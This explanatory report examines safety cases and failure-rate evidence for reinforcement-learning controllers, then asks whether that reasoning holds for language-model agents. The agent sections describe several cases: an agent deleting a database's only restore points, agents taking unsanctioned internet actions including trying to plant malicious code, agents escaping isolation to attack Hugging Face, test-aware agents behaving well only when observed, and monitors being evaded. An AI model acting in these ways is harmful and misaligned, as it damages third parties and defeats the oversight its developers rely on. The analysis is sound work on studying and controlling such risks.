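The general results are weaker than they appear in the table. The 60.8% success rate comes from 500 missions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56.5% to 65.1%, so the true rate could easily be below the required 60%. For the whole interval to lie above 60%, the same success rate would have to come from more than 14,000 missions. The probabilistic model's 60.4% doesn't show that the requirement is met either, because even if it were a direct count over 5,000 missions, the interval would start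 at 59.0%.

The second requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the evidence for it is an average. If half of the missions spent 5 steps there and the other half 26, the average would be 15.5 and half of the missions would break the limit. An average of 15.51 is compatible with as many as 74% of missions exceeding 20 steps. The team presumably had the number of steps for each mission and could have counted how many exceeded the limit. Only the result near the obstacle is conclusive, because an average of 23.48 means that some missions exceeded 20 steps.

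Near the obstacle, the success rate has an interval of about 51% to 64%, so the apparent failure of the first requirement could be due to chance. The collision rate there has an interval of about 5% to 12%, and the tests therefore don't show that the controller meets the third requirement, although the paper counts it as met. In a safety case, the developer has to show that a requirement holds, so an inconclusive result is not enough.

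A reviewer would also want to see the raw data. A collision rate of 7.56% in 1,000 missions would be 75.6 collisions, so either the number of missions or the percentage is wrong. The formulas for the probabilistic model also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended meaning, but an independent check of a safety case should catch such errors.

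The requirements are very lenient by the standards of IEC 61508. A collision probability of 0.1 per mission, at 20 missions an hour, allows two collisions an hour, which is 200,000 times the highest rate SIL 1 permits. Even if each mission lasted a year, the rate would still be slightly too high for SIL 1. The warehouse owner's limit per mission is two million times stricter. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simulated vehicle hits an obstacle, not a person, and Imrie and colleagues chose the figures to illustrate a procedure and don't claim that the vehicle meets any SIL. But the procedure's fifth stage becomes far harder at realistic rates, and AMLAS-RL offers no new way to obtain the evidence it needs.

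The first requirement concerns reliability rather than safety, but without it a policy that never moves could easily pass.

### General rules for safety-related AI

Few official documents say how to approve a learned policy, and most of the detailed guidance concerns supervised learning.

The broadest document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it sets no binding requirements. It covers both AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The warehouse backup is one of these conventional functions.

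According to TR 5469, a developer's ability to show that an AI model meets functional safety requirements depends on how well people understand the process behind it. If a known scientific relationship links inputs to outputs, the developer can demonstrate compatibility with the requirements. This is hard to do if the model is neither transparent nor complete, and a neural network that steers among people falls into that category. TR 5469 also warns that continued learning undermines earlier verification, because the behavior gradually moves away from what the developer tested. Frequent observations can also outweigh rare but critical ones. A policy that kept learning in the warehouse might get better at navigating empty aisles but worse at avoiding the occasional person behind a rack.

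A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to follow. ISO/IEC registered the project for its first part, on requirements, in May 2024. The third part, with examples of application, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. The scope published by BSI includes all AI technologies unless the text says otherwise, so it should cover reinforcement learning. Until the specification is final, the owner can use the drafts as a guide but cannot claim conformity with them.

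### Aviation and road vehicles

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been expanding the set of machine learning techniques it would accept, one technique at a time. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA would at first accept only models trained by supervised learning before entering service, and none in the two most critical categories of equipment. The developer must provide *learning assurance*, which means showing that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well on new data.

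EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning will follow later. EASA (2026) has since released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA does not appear to have published a final version by early October. Even a final version would not automatically add reinforcement learning to the rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the outline of the rulemaking project, is based on the previous issue, which EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

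The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it distinguishes "learned" AI, whose parameters stay fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and that its first approvals will cover only "learned" AI. One early project was a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore the advice, which makes it a much easier case than a policy that controls a vehicle directly.

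Bezzecchi and colleagues also explain why aviation's usual software tests help so little with neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of the code, but a single input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

Road-vehicle standards deal with similar problems, although they do not apply to the warehouse. ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, would apply to a policy that overlooks a pedestrian while all its hardware works. It would require the developer to look for such situations and reduce the risk from them.

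ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this standard and ISO 26262 to AI in general. It says detailed requirements are impossible because the applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Each project therefore has to create its own assurance argument and re-evaluate it periodically while the vehicles are in use. ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods, but its section on deriving detailed requirements for learned models is about supervised learning. A developer of a learned driving policy would have to work out the equivalent for sequences of actions.

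UL 4600 concerns the safety case itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites Koopman's introduction to the standard, "What to include in an autonomous vehicle safety case". The developer of a learned controller has to supply the argument and evidence, and the case has to cover everything it should.

This flexibility suits a new technology, but it gives a lot of power to the people who write the argument, who usually want the system approved.

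### Confirmation bias

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and anyone writing a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among Leveson's main objections to safety cases. It also quotes Haddon-Cave, who found that the safety case for the Nimrod, a British aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006, had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". According to MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, his accident report blamed safety cases for a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

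Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and cites research suggesting that a case without such bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. A learned policy probably makes the problem worse, because developers can choose among many training runs, test scenarios and measures, and can favour the supportive ones without being dishonest. In the York example, the average time in unsafe zones was readily available and below 20, which may be why nobody asked how many missions exceeded the limit.

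Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, count confirmation bias among the credible objections to them. They reject other objections, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list, asks why people who certify civil aircraft would not suffer from the same bias. The question is fair because certifiers also review evidence from a company that wants approval. Even if the bias is equally common elsewhere, safety cases still need some protection against it.

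The obvious protection is independent review. The York procedure partly provides this by keeping the verification plan from the developers. Its advice after the failed tests is less reassuring, because it includes re-evaluating that plan along with the training and the internal tests. There may be good reasons to change a plan, but a team that does so after a failure could also remove the test that the controller failed. The safety case should therefore record every change to the plan.

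*Assurance 2.0* (2020) considers competent outside reviewers a good defence but notes that they usually take part only occasionally, mostly near the end. By then, the owner may have bought the vehicles and rebuilt the aisles.

### Doubts as part of the case

*Assurance 2.0* therefore recommends that authors search for *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt their own case, throughout its development and document what they find. A further step is to write a *counter-case*, a full argument that the system is unsafe. In the warehouse, its author might notice that no dummy crouched in the staged rescues and argue that the system is unsafe for a worker kneeling behind a rack.

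*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a rescue in which the vehicle hit the dummy. An *undercutting* defeater only weakens the support for the claim, such as the absence of crouching dummies. Undercutting defeaters are easier to overlook because nothing has gone wrong.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the developer must defeat each defeater, mitigate it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. The owner could use new tests to defeat the doubt about crouching people, and mount scanners at the ends of the racks to mitigate blind corners. Somebody might still climb down from a rack too close in front of the vehicle for any braking system to help. The owner can only estimate how often this happens and accept the remaining risk,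 or close the aisle to people.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) give a candid list of doubts in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. They worked on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train at Siemens and started from 22 known safety concerns about AI. They found suitable tests or reviews for many of these, but could not show that the detector was reliable in rare situations or that synthetic images were close enough to real ones. The project didn't address uncertainty in the model's outputs. A regulator learns more from these admissions than from a longer list of successful tests. The list of doubts for a learned policy would probably be longer, because a policy chooses actions and the detector does not.

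They treat changes in the nature of obstacles as irrelevant because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. In the warehouse, however, a new uniform or type of hand truck could change how people appear in the policy's input within a week.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) replace claims with questions that developers must answer with evidence, such as whether the system can detect situations outside its training. They tried this with three specialists, two of whom were co-authors. One specialist could not fully answer that question and assumed that the drone already had some sort of detector. The question uncovered a gap, but a developer under pressure could give the same answer and move on. Three users are also far too few to show that questions reduce bias.

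Some researchers try to quantify confidence in the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that these methods give trustworthy results, because their inventors usually test them only on an illustrative example. For the warehouse, a written list of accepted doubts seems more useful than a statement that the case is 97% convincing.

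### Monitoring in operation

A safety case is partly a prediction of how the system will behave, which the owner can check against events. Accidents are too rare to be a good check, since ten vehicles exactly at the owner's limit would have only one dangerous failure in about eleven years. Bragg and Habli call accident figures *lagging indicators* and recommend *leading indicators*, which warn of harm before it occurs.

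The owner can use interventions by the backup controller as an early warning. The requirement allows one rescue per 100 hours, and the developers aimed for one per 1,000. If the owner counts every intervention as a rescue, ten vehicles should have about 1.7 a week at the target rate and 17 at the limit. The owner could set an alarm to go off at six interventions in a week. If interventions are independent, the alarm would go off by chance about once in two and a half years for a fleet at the target rate, and in 99.9% of weeks for a fleet at the limit. If the vehicles start to misjudge people in new uniforms, the owner will probably find out within days.

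The case must also state what happens after an alarm. For example, the owner might reduce the speed limit to 1 m/s until an engineer finds the cause, then revise any claims that are no longer true. ISO/PAS 8800 includes retraining, new validation and renewed approval among its measures during operation. Bragg and Habli discuss a more radical approach, in which the learning system updates its own safety case as it changes, and call the idea highly contentious. This would save work, but the system under review would be writing the case for its own safety.

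Testing a retrained policy in operation is harder than testing a new detector. Zeller and Schnitzer suggest running an AI function in *shadow mode*, where it processes live data but has no control. This works well for an obstacle detector, which can be tested on the same live images, but less well for a policy, because its own steering would have led to different situations.

Intervention counts also miss some dangers. If neither the policy nor the monitor detects a person, the vehicle can pass within a few centimetres of them and the log will still show a normal mission. The owner needs another source of information to find these cases, such as fixed cameras in the aisles or a simple way for workers to report near misses. Workers will report them only if they won't be blamed, even when they stepped out in front of the vehicle.

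## Does the framing hold for language-model agents?

A language model is a neural network that writes text. When connected to software tools, it becomes an agent that can run commands, edit files, send messages and browse the web. The terms of reinforcement learning still apply, since the agent is a policy, a command is an action, and a task such as repairing a database is a mission. But before the vehicle moved, the warehouse owner could write down where it may drive, what counts as a hazard, and roughly how often people step into its path, whereas most of the equivalent information is missing for an agent.

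### No aisles and no hazard list

The vehicle's operational design domain can be stated in one line. An agent with internet access can come across any file, website or instruction, so nobody can list its operating conditions or tell when it is leaving them. A developer can limit these conditions by restricting the agent's tools, for example to reading the files in one folder, but this also rules out many of the tasks people want an agent for. There is also no agreed list of hazards, so two developers using different lists can report different failure rates for the same behavior.

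Harm also depends on what an action means. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent assigned to keep a database's disks from filling up. It finds a backup folder named "active", assumes the name means that the backups are still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the database's only active restore points. The command passes syntax and access checks because it is valid and the agent has permission to run it. The vehicle's monitor can measure distance and speed, but no such measurement distinguishes a harmless deletion from a ruinous one.

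Checking actions one at a time can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a case in which each of a model's steps could look acceptable, but together they led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

Finally, attackers search for ways to make an agent fail, whereas warehouse workers do not look for the situation that the warehouse policy handles worst. If one prompt in a billion makes an agent fail every time, the failure rate in ordinary use is $10^{-9}$ per prompt, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it in every mission. An operational profile that includes attackers therefore depends on the policy's weaknesses, and it changes whenever somebody discovers a new one.

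### A limit on average harm

Constrained optimisation is nevertheless used for language models. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a model that refuses every question is harmless but useless.

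Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the aims. Their crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R$. The harmlessness data trained a cost model $C$, whose output is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The original goal was to maximise the expected reward subject to

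$$C(y, x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average,

$$\mathbb{E}[C(y, x)] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. This is a CMDP constraint, and they enforced it with the Lagrangian method described earlier.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still provoked harmful responses. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Training with a fixed penalty on harm did worse at all seven weights they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

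That is a large improvement, but 2.45% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, because many of the evaluation prompts were meant to provoke harmful responses. The average also lets harmless responses cancel harmful ones. With $d = 0$, nine refusals scored −1 each would offset one very harmful response scored 9. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time, whereas two people watching the warehouse vehicle would rarely disagree about whether it had hit somebody.

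Later work has strengthened the guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its safety limit, and aims to provide a high-confidence guarantee. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as continuing indefinitely and proves that its algorithms converge to the best policy within the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the requirement to every policy run during training, including the slightly altered ones used to collect feedback.

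These probabilities concern whether a policy keeps its expected cost within the limit, though they are easy to misread as chance constraints on harm. A developer could be 99% confident that the expected cost is within the limit and still have a model that gives a seriously harmful response once in a thousand conversations. A limit on the probability of harmful events, or on the cost of the worst conversations, would better match the goal of an owner who wants such events to be rare.

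### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known reliability figures for agents come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success, based on more than a hundred software tasks.

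Both figures come from one curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. These two invented figures fix the rest of the curve:

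| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 99% | 87 seconds |
| 99.99% | 0.4 seconds |

The longest task that meets the warehouse owner's limit of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ failures per mission would take a human 60 millionths of a second. No such task exists, so the last rows mainly show that we can learn little about very high reliability from a curve fitted to ordinary success rates.

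METR (2026) estimates that measured horizons could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for recent models. Horizons also depend on the kind of task, much as a failure rate depends on the operational profile. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

More importantly, the horizon counts the wrong failures for a safety requirement. Giving up on a task counts as a failure even when it is harmless, while finishing the task by deceiving somebody may count as a success. A longer horizon shows that an agent is more capable, which can make its dangerous failures rarer or more serious.

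### Ten runs out of 122

A rare count of dangerous behavior comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its figures imply this breakdown:

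| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% is an average over a mix of models, and no user would run that mix. It would have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5 and about 1% without that model.

The conditions were also unlike those of public use. To test what the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although this doesn't explain every case. A rate from these runs describes an unusual operational profile, and nobody knows how to reweight it to match ordinary use.

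If the runs were independent, 10 in 122 would put the true rate between about 4% and 15%, but they were not, so the sample carries less information than its size suggests. One agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unsanctioned actions belonged to a single line of activity. Common-cause failures can also involve far more agents. METR found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Counting these as 700 independent failures would greatly overstate how much we can learn from the attack about the next incident.

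The 122 runs also reflect a selection effect, since they attracted attention because something went wrong in them. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody noticed, and until it finishes, the right number of runs to divide by is unknown. The incident shows that such behavior is possible, which is alarming, but it does not provide a rate to compare with a SIL.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

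A language model has one statistical advantage over the vehicle. It assigns a probability to every possible response, so an evaluator with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful response is even if the model never produces it.

Suppose that out of 1,000 test prompts, 100 have more than a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of drawing the harmful response, 10 have more than a 1-in-100,000 chance, and one has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance. A test with a single response per prompt would almost certainly produce no harmful responses. But each tenfold rise in probability leaves a tenth as many prompts. If this pattern continues, then even without having seen a failure, the evaluator can forecast that a million prompts in actual use will include about one that draws the harmful response one time in ten.

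This forecast could save a great deal of testing, but it extends the pattern a thousandfold beyond the most dangerous prompt in the test. It also assumes that prompts in use resemble the test prompts, which is false once somebody searches for dangerous ones. Finally, it works best for a specific response, whereas an agent can cause the same damage through too many sequences of commands for any evaluator to add up their probabilities.

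### Tests that the agent can recognise

Every estimate so far assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A relay cannot distinguish the two, and the warehouse policy might react differently to a dummy than to a person, but only because they look different. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about AI testing, so it may infer from an artificial-looking task that it is being tested, and could then behave differently.

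Suppose an agent recognises a fraction $r$ of its tests, behaves safely in all of them, and fails in a fraction $p$ of all other missions. Testers will then measure a failure rate of $p(1-r)$. After $n$ missions without a failure, the rule of three becomes

$$p < \frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

With 300,000 failure-free missions, the upper bound on the failure rate is $10^{-5}$ if the agent never recognises a test and $10^{-3}$ if it recognises 99% of them. If it recognises every test, no number of missions gives a bound. More testing doesn't help unless the engineer also knows how often the agent recognises a test. Training could make the problem worse, because an agent that behaves well only when observed earns as much reward as one that always behaves well.

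A test can also overstate the danger, because an agent that believes the people in it are invented might do things it would avoid if it knew they were real. This holds at least for agents that can correctly tell fictional scenarios from real ones. AISI does not know to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and describes its evidence as mixed.

### A safety case for a training run

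Some developers have turned to safety cases because they lack a usable failure rate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier models, the most capable models, use safety cases to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about such safety cases nascent. The context that a safety case needs is hard to supply for a general-purpose agent.

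In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behavior and how the developer contains the model and monitors the run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

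The most detailed proposals concern the people involved. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team would look for flaws in the case and write a dissent report, which the training team would have to answer. Several senior leaders would then review the case, each able to veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, and auditors would get enough access to check the argument.

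The dissent report resembles the counter-case an engineer might write against the warehouse vehicle. It is a good defence against confirmation bias, though its author still works for the company that wants the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key* reports that developers should also set thresholds that block further progress and track whether models recognise tests. Tracking this would give some information about $r$, as long as recognition leaves visible traces. The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, so a model that passes would need a separate argument before anyone used it.

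A training run creates a long series of policies instead of one fixed version, and the case has to be ready before those policies exist. It therefore has to rely mostly on containment and monitoring, which the developer can examine in advance. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the proposal is enough but considers it "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carries it out in full.

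### Can layers replace the missing statistics?

Engineers seldom trust a single safeguard, and they can add a second without knowing the policy's failure rate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) applies this idea with four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm or raise an alarm. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

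There is some evidence that the layers work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. A replay is an easy test, because OpenAI built the monitors after studying the incident and the recorded agents could not react to them. Better evidence comes from a real event in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

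The objection is that a test-aware agent can defeat several safety layers at once. If safety tests overlook one dangerous agent in 100, the monitor misses one dangerous action in 100, and these failures are independent, a dangerous action by a dangerous agent gets past both with a probability of $10^{-4}$. But OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring depends on how much of a model's intentions appears in its reasoning and actions. If the agents that hide their intentions in tests also hide them from the monitor, the probability rises to $10^{-2}$. The vehicle's laser scanner avoids this problem because it detects a person regardless of what the policy is doing.

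This is a strong argument against multiplying the layers' failure rates but a weak one against having layers. Layers that work without the agent's cooperation, such as cutting the network connection or stopping the model, transfer best to language-model agents. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Even these layers have no fixed failure rate, because a more capable agent may find a gap that earlier agents missed.

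An alert can also come too late. Fifteen minutes is fast enough for an attack that takes 30 hours, but the agent that deleted the restore points needed only one command. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, and He and Yu, who work for a vendor of such systems, tested one on 500 constructed scenarios. A single AI checker approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while a panel of different models approved 0.3%. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where different checkers would be most likely to make the same mistake. If an agent proposed one unsafe change every 100 hours, even the panel would approve $3 \times 10^{-5}$ unsafe changes per hour, 30 times the warehouse owner's limit.
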